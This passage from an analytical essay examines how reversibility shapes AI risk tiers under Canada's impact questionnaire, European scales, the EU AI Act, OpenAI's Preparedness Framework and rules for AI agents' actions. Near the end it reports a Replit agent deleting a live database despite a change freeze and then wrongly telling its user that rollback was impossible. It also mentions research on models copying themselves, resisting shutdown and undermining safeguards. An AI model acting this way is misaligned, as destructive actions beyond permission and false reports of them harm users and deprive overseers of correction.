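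The same document contains better evidence. Staff manually check a random sample of the claims that the model expects to stay the same, and recalculate any claim if the client asks about it. Both measures help, but less than they might seem to. Suppose the department closes 100,000 claims and 5,000 of the claimants were owed more. If staff check 500 closed claims at random, they will find about 25 of the errors. That is enough to show a problem, but the other 4,975 people will get their money only if the department then reviews the rest of the claims.

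The first model scored 27 points and was in Level II, while the later one scored 30 but was in Level I. This can happen because levels depend on the percentage of available points, and the questionnaire had grown between the two versions. A score of 30 is 23.8% of the 126 points available in the 2024 edition.

The later model's score was close enough to a level boundary for the answer on reversibility to matter. On the scale supposed above, "irreversible" would have raised its score to 33, or 26.2%, and put it in Level II. The department would then have had to get an expert review, give public notice that it was using the system, and explain any refusal to the person concerned. "Irreversible" would have been the wrong answer with a few hundred dollars at stake. But because the department's own answers put the model in Level I, no outside expert had to check them. Expert review is required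 only for systems that already have a fairly high score, so a department that wrongly answers "reversible" may avoid the review that would have caught the mistake.

Two assessments from one branch of one department are weak evidence about the rest of the government, but they show that an assessment can be complete and meet the formal requirements without any evidence that the department could correct its errors. Under the 2026 guidance, departments should be ready to supply documents on request, so they need not submit the evidence with their answers. The 2025 revision of the questionnaire added more detailed questions about impacts and more space for explanations, but a department could still give the same paragraph as its explanation.

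The guidance is also inconsistent about what the question covers, referring in some places to the reversibility of the decision and in others to the reversibility of the impacts. The question itself concerns impacts, but an official who has the decision in mind could answer "reversible" for almost anything, since staff can cancel nearly any decision even if they cannot undo its impacts.

### Counting permanence twice

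The questionnaire has separate questions on the reversibility of impacts, how long they last, and how large they are in areas such as health, rights and economic interests. A decision that left someone permanently disabled would score highly on all three. An official might rate the health impact as very high mainly because it was permanent, which would count the permanence three times.

Assessors can avoid most of this overlap by defining each question separately. Size can mean how bad the harm is while it lasts, duration how long it would last if nobody intervened, and reversibility how much people could get back if somebody did. Suppose an immigration office wrongly refuses a student's permit. The size is moderate, because she cannot start her course. The duration could be years if nobody intervenes. Reversibility depends on the date, because the office could correct the mistake in a week,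 which would restore everything if term has not begun, but she may lose a year if she has missed the start.

The overlap can also lower a score. Suppose a system has 89 points, three of them because its impacts are "difficult to reverse", and the department has 60 mitigation points. The department then sets up an appeals process. It changes its answer to "reversible", which reduces the risk score to 87, and earns two more mitigation points for the same process. With 62 mitigation points, it gets the deduction, which brings the score down to 74. The appeals process has moved the system from Level III to Level II without anyone asking how long an appeal takes.

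Another problem with adding up the points is that irreversibility adds the same amount to the total whether the harm is trivial or terrible. The following example compares three harms, scored from one to four for size and for irreversibility.

| Harm | Size | Irreversibility | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An office permanently deletes a record that nobody needs | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| A million people are paid three days late | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
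| Patients die after wrong advice | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Adding the scores puts the deaths only three points above the late payments. Multiplying them gives the deaths a score four times as high, which is closer to what most people would want. Neither result is precise, since the scores only rank the harms and a four is not exactly twice as bad as a two. Still, multiplication reflects the fact that permanence matters more when the thing lost matters more, which a sum of 65 questions does not.

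The Canadian approach bases a system's level on many concerns so that no single answer dominates. This is reasonable for most systems, and it keeps departments from ending up in Level IV over a deleted record. It does not work for the few systems whose mistakes are both grave and permanent, because low scores on everything else can still give them a low level.

### The French and Council of Europe scales

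The French data protection authority, the CNIL, avoids double counting by making reversibility part of severity. It rates the severity of harm to people whose data is misused on four levels. At the lowest level, people suffer inconveniences they can get over without difficulty, and at the highest they suffer serious, perhaps irreversible, consequences they may never get over. The two levels in between depend on how hard recovery would be.

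This scale's advantage is that it starts from the person harmed, so an official cannot justify the lowest rating just by pointing out that staff can cancel the decision. But people without savings can recover from less harm than people with savings, so it is safer to rate the harm for the least protected people the system is likely to affect.

A single severity score also doesn't show why a system received it. Two departments might each run a system scored at the third level, one because it causes a large loss that people recover from slowly and the other because it causes a small permanent loss. The first department should speed up its repairs and the second should concentrate on preventing mistakes, but neither could tell this from the score.

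The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, has a method called HUDERIA for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors consider a harm's scale, scope, reversibility and probability separately. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for data science and AI, uses a similar list in its guidance and takes its standard for what counts as repair from the United Nations principles.

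The Turing guidance also warns that cumulative harms are often harder to identify than the direct effects of a single project, because they build up in small steps. This warning applies to all these scales. Suppose three agencies rely on the same wrong address and each stops a payment to the same family in the same month. Each agency can restore its own payment within six weeks, so each rates its system as reversible. If the family could manage for two months without any one of the payments but only three weeks without all of them, all three ratings are wrong, and no agency could have discovered this by assessing only its own system.

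### What would count as evidence

*Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* points out that the impacts an assessor records are imperfect proxies for the harms people suffer. A "reversible" rating is an especially weak proxy if it rests on an official's opinion. Timed drills, past correction rates and accounts from people affected by past mistakes would all strengthen it.

The rehearsals described earlier, such as tracing 200 people from closed cases, start from a list of known errors, so they don't measure how long it takes to notice errors. A department could measure this by planting errors. It might add 100 invented claimants to a test copy of the system, have the software wrongly stop their payments, and see whether the staff who monitor it notice. If staff find and correct 88 of the errors within the recovery window, the success rate is 88%, with a 95% confidence interval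 of roughly 80% to 94%. A rule could reserve the answer "reversible" for departments that correct at least 95% of planted errors in time, and this department would then have to choose a worse answer.

Setting the threshold takes judgement, and a department could cheat by warning its staff. Even so, a rate measured this way would be much better than an opinion. Like a reversibility rating, it would no longer be valid once the staff or the system changed.

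For a system already in use, or one that replaces an older system, past corrections are the easiest evidence to obtain. They are also easy to misread, because agencies know how many complaints they received but not how many mistakes they made. Suppose an agency made 50,000 decisions last year, and 400 people showed that theirs was wrong. The agency corrected 380 of these within 60 days, so it reports a correction rate of 95%. An independent team then checks a random sample of 1,000 of the year's decisions, as originally made, and finds 40 wrong. That suggests the agency made about 2,000 errors, so the 380 it corrected in time are about 19% of the total.

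The sample is small, so the true number of errors could plausibly be from 1,400 to 2,600. The correction rate would then be between 15% and 27%, still far below 95%. The audit should also be independent of the people who handle complaints. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a correction rate based on the recovery agency's unreliable first check would have been far too high.

Neither drills nor correction rates show whether people got back what they had lost, so an assessor has to ask them. The Dutch tax authority could use its own records to count the money it had repaid, but not the homes and years that families had lost while they waited. In a useful survey, assessors would ask people whose cases the agency had corrected how long they waited, what they gave up in the meantime, and whether they were back in the position they were in before the error.

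The people who lost most are often the hardest to reach, since they may have moved or stopped opening official letters. Suppose an agency writes to 200 people whose cases it has corrected, and 90 of the 120 who reply say they have fully recovered. The recovery rate is 75% among those who replied, but for all 200 it could be anywhere from 45%, if none of the other 80 recovered, to 85%, if all of them did. The agency should publish the whole range and try to find some of the missing 80, perhaps through charities or legal advisers. People may also overstate their losses if they hope for compensation, so an assessor should check a sample of answers against rent records or medical letters, with the respondents' consent.

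Asking people about their losses does not by itself give them power over the result. The same paper on impact assessments warns that public participation is not the same as accountability to the public. A department could run a careful survey and still choose "reversible". That would be harder if the department had to publish the survey next to its answer and an outside reviewer could change the answer when the two did not match.

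## How reversibility decides the tier in law and in company rules

Evidence about reversibility changes a system's tier only if the rule gives reversibility enough weight. In Canada's questionnaire, whether a harm is reversible probably changes the score by three points out of 169. Under other rules, reversibility can decide the tier or have no effect.

### Points, factors, conditions and overrides

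A rule can use reversibility in four ways. It can award points toward a total, as Canada does. It can make reversibility one factor for an official to weigh against others. It can make irreversibility a condition, so that a system enters the strict tier only if its harm is irreversible and meets another test, such as severity. Or it can make irreversibility an override, which puts a system in the strict tier whatever else is true of it.

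| Form | What happens to a borderline system if its harm turns out to be irreversible |
|---|---|
| Points | It moves up only if it was already within a few points of the boundary |
| Factor | It may move up, depending on how the official weighs the other factors |
| Condition | It moves up if it also passes the other tests, and otherwise stays where it is |
| Override | It moves up, however small the harm |

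Suppose a regulator has to sort 200 systems into a routine tier and a strict one. Thirty could do severe harm and 40 could do irreversible harm, including ten that could do harm that is both. If the strict tier is only for harm that is both severe and irreversible, it will contain ten systems, and the 20 that could do severe but reversible harm will get routine treatment. If the regulator adds an override that moves every system capable of irreversible harm into the strict tier, that tier will contain 40 systems, 30 of which could not do severe harm.

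Mistakes about reversibility also matter more when it is a condition or an override than when it is one part of a points system. If an assessor wrongly rates one of the ten most dangerous systems as reversible, that system leaves the strict tier, however badly it does on the other tests. In a points system, the same mistake changes its score by a few points. Timed drills and independent audits are therefore most valuable where the reversibility rating can decide the tier.

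Pure overrides seem rare in rules for whole systems. Klinke and Renn's scheme comes close. An extreme score on any one criterion takes a risk out of their normal area, but the other scores then help decide its class. Overrides are better suited to rules for single actions, such as a requirement that a person approve anything an AI agent cannot undo.

### Adding uses to the EU's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act treats reversibility as a factor. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes the Act's four tiers, which run from minimal risk, which carries no new duties, to unacceptable risk, which is banned. Most of the argument concerns the high-risk tier, just below the ban. Annex III of the Act lists many of the uses in that tier, such as sifting job applications and deciding who qualifies for welfare.

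A company finds its tier by looking for its use on the list, and reversibility plays little part in that. Reversibility matters when the European Commission considers changing the list. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III* reproduces the rule as legislators adopted it in 2024. The Commission may add a use if it falls within an area the list already covers and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already there.

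To compare the risks, the Commission must consider eleven criteria, including how many people a system could affect, whether those people can opt out, and how much good the system would do. The Act does not weight these criteria, so the Commission could in principle leave a use off the list because its benefits are large, even if its mistakes are hard to correct.

Point (i) of the criteria is how far an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available to correct it. But under the same point, an outcome that adversely affects health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily corrigible or reversible.

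This addition seems to make the criterion almost useless, because the Commission can list a use only on the basis of those harms. Suppose it compares a tool that wrongly delays housing benefit by a week with one that wrongly sends patients for surgery. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights covers housing assistance, so both tools affect either health or a fundamental right. The Act therefore treats neither outcome as easily reversible, and a yes-or-no answer would not help the Commission tell the two tools apart.

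The word "easily" may keep the criterion useful. The Commission has to consider the "extent" to which an outcome can be corrected, and a late payment can be reversed with some effort, while the removal of a healthy kidney is permanent. If the addition rules out only the most favourable rating, the Commission can still treat the surgical tool as worse. This is probably the best reading, since it fits the words and keeps a distinction that matters to the people harmed.

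Alternatively, "outcome" might include what the system produces before anyone acts on it. If a tool wrongly flags a claim and a caseworker notices the error before any payment stops, the flag has had no adverse impact and was easy to correct. The criterion would then measure whether people can catch mistakes in time. That is useful to know, but it overlaps with another of the eleven criteria, whether a human can override the system.

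On either reading, the addition prevents a company from arguing that its tool belongs off the list because an agency can easily restart a payment. The Canadian department that rated closed benefit claims as "reversible", mainly because the sums were small, would have had to defend its answer differently under the EU rule.

The drawback is that an agency that can repair its mistakes within a day gets little more credit than one that takes a year. This may discourage developers from building undo functions.

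#### Redress that counts and redress that does not

Point (k) also concerns recovery. It requires the Commission to consider how far existing EU law provides effective redress, excluding claims for damages. The exclusion follows the distinction between restoring people and compensating them. A legal power to reinstate a lost benefit would count, but a right to sue for money would not.

Read literally, point (k) counts only redress under EU law. Welfare appeals mostly come under national law, so a country could not cite its quick and fair tribunals to keep a welfare tool off the list. This strictness seems justified because the list applies in every member state, and claimants in countries with slow tribunals need the protection more.

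The Commission can also remove a use from the list if the use no longer poses significant risks and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. It must consider the same criteria. A vendor that develops a better way to correct mistakes would therefore probably need to show that fewer people are harmed in the first place.

The AI Omnibus, an EU regulation amending the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. It postponed the duties for uses listed in Annex III by 16 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. In the meantime, agencies can keep installing these systems and come to depend on them. An agency that loses 15% of its caseworkers each year and does not replace them would lose about a fifth of them over those 16 months.

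### General-purpose models

Companies that make general-purpose AI models, which other firms build into their own products, have separate duties under the AI Act. They can use the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply, although following it is not conclusive proof. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups for its safety and security chapter. The chapter applies only to makers of models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models that could do harm on a very large scale.

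A company that signs the code lists the risks its model might pose, analyses each one's nature and sources, and decides which are systemic. In this analysis, it can consider how hard a harm would be to undo. This factor can help qualify a risk as systemic, but it cannot exempt a risk that every signatory must treat as systemic. Where the guidance on types of risk is unclear, signatories are to interpret it in light of the probability and severity of harm, so permanence would matter mainly because it makes a harm more severe.

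Under the code, each company defines its own tiers, justifies them, and describes the safeguards each tier would require. It must also review its framework at least once a year after releasing a model, and sooner if safeguards are likely to become much less effective. In effect, a reversibility rating would need to be renewed each year.

The EU uses irreversibility as a condition in its rules on reporting incidents. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company has two days to report an incident if its model has led to a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

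The two-day deadline applies only if a disruption is both serious and irreversible. If an AI model caused an outage like CrowdStrike's, the disruption would be serious but probably not irreversible, so the deadline would not apply, even though the authorities might be most able to help in the first two days. A company may also not know by then whether a disruption is permanent. It would be safer to report any serious disruption quickly and correct the report later, since an unnecessary report is easy to withdraw.

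Under the code, companies should also set up ways to trace incidents in advance by recording the information that leads up to them. Otherwise, that information may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident. Agency B had this problem because its decisions were overwritten.

### OpenAI's condition

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI tracks an area of ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm with older tools, such as those of 2021. The harm must also be "instantaneous or irremediable".

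OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Its fifth criterion covers harms that people feel immediately as well as harms that are inevitable because there is no feasible remedy, so a harm doesn't strictly have to be irreversible to meet it.

| | A remedy is feasible | No remedy is feasible |
|---|---|---|
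| Harm felt immediately | Meets the criterion | Meets the criterion |
| Harm felt slowly | Does not meet it | Meets the criterion |

A harm meets the fifth criterion unless it is both slow and repairable. A cyberattack that closed a country's banks for a week and cost $300 billion would therefore meet it, even if the banks later recovered every record.

Speed and permanence are probably combined because neither leaves much chance to respond afterwards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the five criteria as the reason to make preparing in advance a priority. If a harm develops slowly and people can still repair it, a company can wait for evidence before acting. The option-value argument uses much the same reasoning.

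Slow harms can change category. An assessor in 1930 who foresaw the Montreal Protocol might have concluded that CFCs did not meet the criterion, because a remedy was feasible, even though the ozone layer is still recovering. A remedy that is feasible in the first year may no longer be feasible by the twentieth, once people depend on the technology. OpenAI's definition sets no deadline or budget for the remedy, so two assessors could apply it honestly and disagree.

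#### What the criteria leave out

OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. When it explained why it had separated the third from other kinds of autonomy, it called the risk "potentially irremediable" because AI abilities might grow faster than anyone could follow. This is the clearest case of permanence affecting the choice.

OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion under its framework. The company cites its definition of severe harm and says that many of the problems need societal solutions, but it does not claim that the effects of persuasion are reversible. It also dropped nuclear and radiological risks, partly because it cannot study them fully without classified information.

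The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework applies only to specific, named risks that meet all the criteria at once. His objection is most convincing for the requirement that a risk be measurable. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people could permanently lose their influence through many small steps, the harm would be irremediable, but nobody has a test that shows how close a given model brings us to it, so OpenAI would not track it under a strict reading of the criteria. The case for caution about irreversible harm is strongest when people know little about the risk, so requiring measurability excludes some of the cases that most need caution.

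OpenAI's "Research Categories" cover risks that it studies but that do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. These include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its ability to undermine its safeguards. A risk in this group can later become a tracked one, but until then it has no thresholds of its own.

Once OpenAI tracks an area, the tier depends on what the model can do, and reversibility has no further role. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computers. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

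Under the framework, publishing a model's weights can change the risk and counts as a change in deployment, which may require a fresh assessment even if the model is the same.

#### The version in force

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework again before it had one. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company would change the framework to cover training as well as release. OpenAI cited an incident involving Hugging Face and early signs that its Astra model might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as under way.

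Two weeks later, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level. *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 update as the framework OpenAI was applying, so the expected revision had apparently not yet been published. At the end of September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the evidence OpenAI wants before continuing a training run, and mentioned that a framework to codify them was still in preparation. The five criteria, including "instantaneous or irremediable", therefore seem to have remained in place through that summer.

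### The same company under a different rule

OpenAI says that a framework from Meta, another AI developer, partly inspired its five criteria. OpenAI also wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* for regulators, to explain how it meets the EU code and a Californian law on the most advanced models. That document covers many of the same models but leaves out the condition on reversibility.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
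|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident |
| Condition on permanence | "Instantaneous or irremediable" | None in the definition |
| Manipulation of the public | Outside | Included |

The governance framework uses the two traditional measures, the scale and probability of harm, to judge the risk that remains after safeguards. Permanence would therefore have to count as part of scale.

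Including manipulation has had limited results so far. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and has not described tiers for it, though it has for the other three categories. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This would be reasonable if people could repair the damage once they found it, but an influence campaign may not come to light until after an election. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024 over suspected manipulation, and the country voted again the following May. Such reruns are rare, and in most countries a government that won through manipulation would probably serve out its term.

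The document takes the opposite approach to uncertainty from Canada's questionnaire, which gives unknown answers the lowest possible score. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. For harms that nobody can repair, OpenAI's approach is clearly better, although a company applying it to its own models still decides what it cannot rule out.

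### A fraud tool under each rule

Suppose a welfare agency buys a tool that flags possible fraud. It flags 2,000 claims a month, and the agency stops each payment while staff investigate. They find that 600 of the claims were valid and pay the arrears after about six weeks. In that time, about six of each month's 600 households lose their homes.

Under Canada's rules, the agency could argue for "reversible" because of the 594 households or for "irreversible" because of the other six. The level would probably be the same either way.

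In the EU, the tool would be high-risk if it helps to decide who is eligible for welfare, even if no household had ever lost its home. The vendor might argue that the tool only selects files for checking. If that argument succeeded, the Commission could consider adding such tools to the high-risk list. Claimants can't opt out and are often in a weak position, and both facts would favour adding them. The vendor could not use the six-week repairs as proof that mistakes are easily reversible.

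The code of practice would not apply to the tool, because it covers makers of general-purpose models. If the vendor had built the tool on such a model, the model's maker would have to consider foreseeable uses, but wrongly stopping people's benefits is unlikely to count as a systemic risk.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would not cover the harm either. Even the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, with an expected cost of up to €11.6 billion, was far below the framework's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. Because the harm is not severe enough to qualify, its permanence makes no difference. The Dutch figure is well above the $1 billion threshold in the governance framework, but years of separate decisions are not obviously "a single incident", and benefit errors do not fit any of that framework's four categories.

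| Rule | What it classifies | Effect of the six evictions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire | One department's system | Up to about three points | Level probably unchanged |
| EU AI Act | The use | None if the use is on the list | High-risk |
| EU code of practice | General-purpose models | None | Outside |
| Preparedness Framework | Abilities of OpenAI's models | None, since the harm is too small | Outside |
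| An override for irremediable harm | Any system | Decisive | Strict tier |

The results differ mainly because the rules classify different things. OpenAI's framework is meant for catastrophes, so it is not a flaw that it leaves out six evictions a month. In this case the two rules would not even cover the same harm, though a reader might expect them to agree because both use irreversibility.

The rules also give the agency different incentives to improve. Suppose it decides to keep paying people while staff investigate. If the average payment is £100 a week, the 1,400 claimants flagged each month who turn out to be ineligible receive an extra £840,000 in total over six weeks, some of which the agency may recover. Six households a month keep their homes, and the other 594 avoid six weeks without money. This change would barely affect the Canadian score or the EU tier, but an override would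 move the tool to the routine tier. However, the override is also the only one of the five rules that would put a harmless filing system in the strict tier because it permanently deletes a useless record.

### Whether safeguards should lower the tier

If the agency builds a better means of repair, regulators have to decide whether to move the tool to a lower tier or count the improvement only towards the duties of its current tier. Canada deducts points for mitigation, which can lower the tier. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system stays high-risk however good its safeguards are. As Teichmann explains, its maker must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level and should not deploy the system otherwise.

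OpenAI no longer lowers a model's risk tier to account for safeguards. Under its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI reported a model's risk before and after mitigation. It also promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). Under the 2025 version, the tier depends on the model's abilities, so a High model remains High, but OpenAI may release it once the safeguards are good enough.

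The argument for lowering the tier is that repair reduces harm. It would be odd to give Agency A and Agency B the same tier just because they ran identical software. A lower tier also rewards an agency for doing more than the minimum. Safeguards can be expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, and companies will be slower to pay for such safeguards if they get nothing in return.

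When a safeguard lowers a technology's tier, the rules may no longer require that safeguard. Suppose only the strict tier requires an offline backup. An agency installs one, qualifies for the routine tier, and can then cancel the backup contract. Cancelling should return the agency to the strict tier, but there might be no check until the next assessment.

Planned safeguards are less reliable still. Suppose a system has a 10% chance each year of causing a £50 million loss, so its expected loss is £5 million, and the strict tier begins at £1 million. A backup that works 90% of the time would reduce the expected loss to £500,000 and put the system in the routine tier. Now suppose there is a 15% chance that the agency never installs the backup or lets it lapse. The expected loss in £ million is

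$$5 \times (1 - 0.85 \times 0.9) \approx 1.2$$

and the system belongs in the strict tier after all.

Even when the tier stays fixed, the duties attached to it can be vague or change. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post, complains that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally do not state how confident the company must be that they work. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. A model could then stay at the High level while its safeguards became weaker.

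A good compromise would be to count a safeguard towards the tier only if it already exists, it has worked in a realistic test, and the operator is legally required to maintain it. An operator that got a lower tier because of a safeguard would then break the rules by cancelling it. The EU's Article 7 takes a version of this approach. It requires the Commission to consider measures to prevent or minimise risks where existing EU law provides for them, which excludes a company's promises. Regulators could also publish the tier with and without safeguards, as OpenAI once did with its risk levels, to show how much the tier depends on them.

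It makes sense to give safeguards more credit when they are harder to abandon. A split gene drive loses its ability to spread because of how engineers built it, and no later budget cut can change that, while a reserve of trained caseworkers lasts only as long as somebody pays their wages.

The case for lowering the tier is weakest when nobody can repair the harm, because the safeguard then has to work before the harm occurs. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding worrying activity by a model in training. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An hour is quick to correct a welfare payment, but too slow if the model has already copied a hospital's patient records to somebody else's computer.

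## Reversible and irreversible actions by AI agents

An AI model can copy a hospital's patient records to another computer only if somebody has given it the tools. A model with tools that search files, run code or send messages is usually called an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as AI systems that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments, such as making phone calls or buying goods online. An agent can act directly, whereas a chatbot only gives its user an answer and the user decides what to do with it.

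The tiers described so far apply to whole systems, which works badly for agents because a single agent's actions vary in how reversible they are. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to email a customer about a late delivery and then tidy the customer database. The office can delete the email while it is a draft but can't take it back after the customer has read it. The agent then deletes 400 records that look like duplicates, and whether the office can recover them depends on its backups. Rating each action is more informative than rating the whole agent, because a cautious rating would label nearly every useful agent "irreversible".

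### When an action is reversible

Suppose an agent takes an action in state $s$, which leads to state $s'$. The state includes everything that matters to the people affected, such as files, bank balances and what other people know. Let $C(s', s)$ be the lowest cost of getting from $s'$ back to $s$, or to a state that those people could accept as equivalent. With a budget of $B$, the action is reversible if

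$$C(s', s) \le B$$

If an action cannot be undone, the cost of reversing it is infinite. This applies the earlier definition of a reversible harm to a single action, so the assessor still has to set a deadline for the reversal and say who pays for it.

The same command can be reversible in one situation and irreversible in another. Suppose an AI agent deletes 400 of an office's records. If the office has a backup from the previous night, a technician can restore them in an hour for £40. If it has only paper files, staff must retype the records at ten minutes each, which takes about 67 hours and costs about £1,300 at £20 an hour. With a budget of £500, the office can reverse the deletion only if it has a backup. If it has neither a backup nor paper files, it cannot restore the records on any budget.

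Restoring the earlier state also means undoing any rights an action gave other people. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, notes that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers further obligations, such as a contract or a sale. An agent can easily move a meeting it booked on the wrong day, but if it accepts a supplier's offer by mistake, even in one line of text, it may have committed its owner to paying.

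### Series of actions

People can often undo a series of reversible actions by working backwards, but the time and effort add up and can make the series as a whole irreversible. For example, if an agent makes 500 edits that each take two minutes to undo, undoing them all takes nearly 17 hours. An office that has one person to do the work and needs its files back within one working day could not finish in time.

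An action can also make another action irreversible. Suppose an agent clearing disk space deletes a backup. This is reversible, because someone can make a new copy from the original. The agent then deletes the original, which would have been reversible while the backup still existed. Software that checked whether both deletions were reversible before the agent started would have allowed both, so it has to check each action just before the agent takes it.

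The risk is greater when private data is involved. Suppose an agent copies customers' addresses into a report folder. Later it publishes the folder on the company's website, as it does every Friday. This was harmless on other Fridays because the folder contained nothing private, but this time strangers may save the addresses before staff take the page down. A rule that rates actions by type would still classify both steps as reversible, because anyone could delete the copy and staff can take down a web page in a minute.

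IMDA recommends taint tracing, in which a company maps its agents' workflows to see how untrusted data could move through them. A company could trace private data the same way and require approval before any folder containing it becomes public.

### Tools for undoing and preventing actions

Ordinary software already has much of the recovery infrastructure that agents need. Some of it helps people undo an action, and some gives them a chance to stop the action before it happens.

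| Mechanism | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | The system keeps earlier versions of files and databases for a set period | It does not reach copies held elsewhere |
| Delayed execution | The system holds an email or payment for a while before sending it | Somebody must notice the mistake during the delay |
| Trial run | The agent works on a copy, and a person checks the result before applying it | The copy may differ from the real system |
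| Transaction limit | The system refuses payments or deletions above a set size | It caps the loss but does not recover it |
| Rollback | The operator of a service voids or reverses what the agent did | The operator has to agree |

A delay is useful only if it is longer than the time needed to detect a fault. Suppose an agent writes 200 emails an hour and the system holds each one for 15 minutes. If the agent starts to send wrong prices and staff notice within 15 minutes, they can cancel every bad email. If they take an hour, 150 will already have gone.

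Transaction limits should apply to totals as well as single payments. An agent with a limit of £500 per payment could still lose £150,000 by making 300 payments. IMDA describes a better arrangement at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong that uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the company sets a ceiling for the whole bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks each of the agent's actions against such limits and blocks any that exceed them.

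Chan and colleagues propose extending rollbacks to many more services that agents use. Banks can already void fraudulent transactions, and social media companies can take down posts. A rollback system for agents would need a way to undo an action and a way for people to request it. Chan and colleagues cite software by Patil and colleagues that can return to a saved state after a language model has acted. Rollbacks could also make people more willing to let their agents trade. Two users could agree to reverse a deal if an independent monitor found that one agent had tricked the other into ignoring its safeguards.

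Businesses may resist having to reverse agents' actions. For example, an online shop would struggle to predict demand if customers' agents could cancel orders at unpredictable rates. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could step in where the benefits of reversal outweigh such difficulties, as the United States did when it gave consumers the right to dispute fraudulent card payments.

They also warn of moral hazard. If rollbacks are easy, developers have less reason to build good oversight and users have less reason to watch their agents, while the rollback system's operator bears the cost. One remedy they mention is to charge users part of that cost, as insurers do. A user who pays the first £50 of every rollback still has a reason to be careful.

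None of these mechanisms can undo an injury caused by an agent that controls a robot, make a reader forget a secret, or reverse what a program has already done on a stranger's computer. Only delays, trial runs and limits help with such actions, because they work beforehand.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

The best available figure for how often AI agents take irreversible actions comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The study used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent), sampled at random from the public API that other companies use to build products on Claude. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, though Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because Claude sometimes identified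 human involvement where there was none.

A share of 0.8% is still about 8,000 actions in the sample, and it could affect a large share of tasks. If a task takes 50 actions and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that the task includes at least one is

$$1 - 0.992^{50} \approx 0.33$$

The true share of tasks is probably lower, because irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain jobs. An agent that answers customers' letters will take many such actions, while one that edits code on a programmer's own machine may take none.

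The 0.8% figure could be too high or too low. Claude judged each call from its immediate context, so it would often have been unable to tell whether a customer kept backups. Anthropic also analysed each call separately, so it could not detect a series of reversible actions with an irreversible result. For privacy reasons, its staff could not read the underlying data, although they checked the classifications against internal data where possible. Some of the calls came from tests and had no real effects.

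The sample also covers only one company's models, in late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where version history is standard. Sampling by call gives more weight to long jobs with repeated file edits, which are mostly easy to undo. If agents move further into finance and customer service, as Anthropic expects, the share of irreversible actions will probably rise.

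### A deletion that an agent wrongly called permanent

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company whose tools write software from plain-language instructions. The agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had put a freeze on all changes (Fortune, 2025).

In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that when he looked for a way to recover the data, the agent told him a rollback was impossible because every version of the database was gone. He tried one anyway and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's instructions already described a rollback that covered database changes.

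The deletion was therefore reversible, but the agent's mistake could have made the loss permanent. Replit's *Data recovery* now gives Core customers seven days of history for live databases, and Pro and Teams customers 28 days. A Core customer who believed a similar message and spent eight days rebuilding the data by hand would no longer be able to restore the original.

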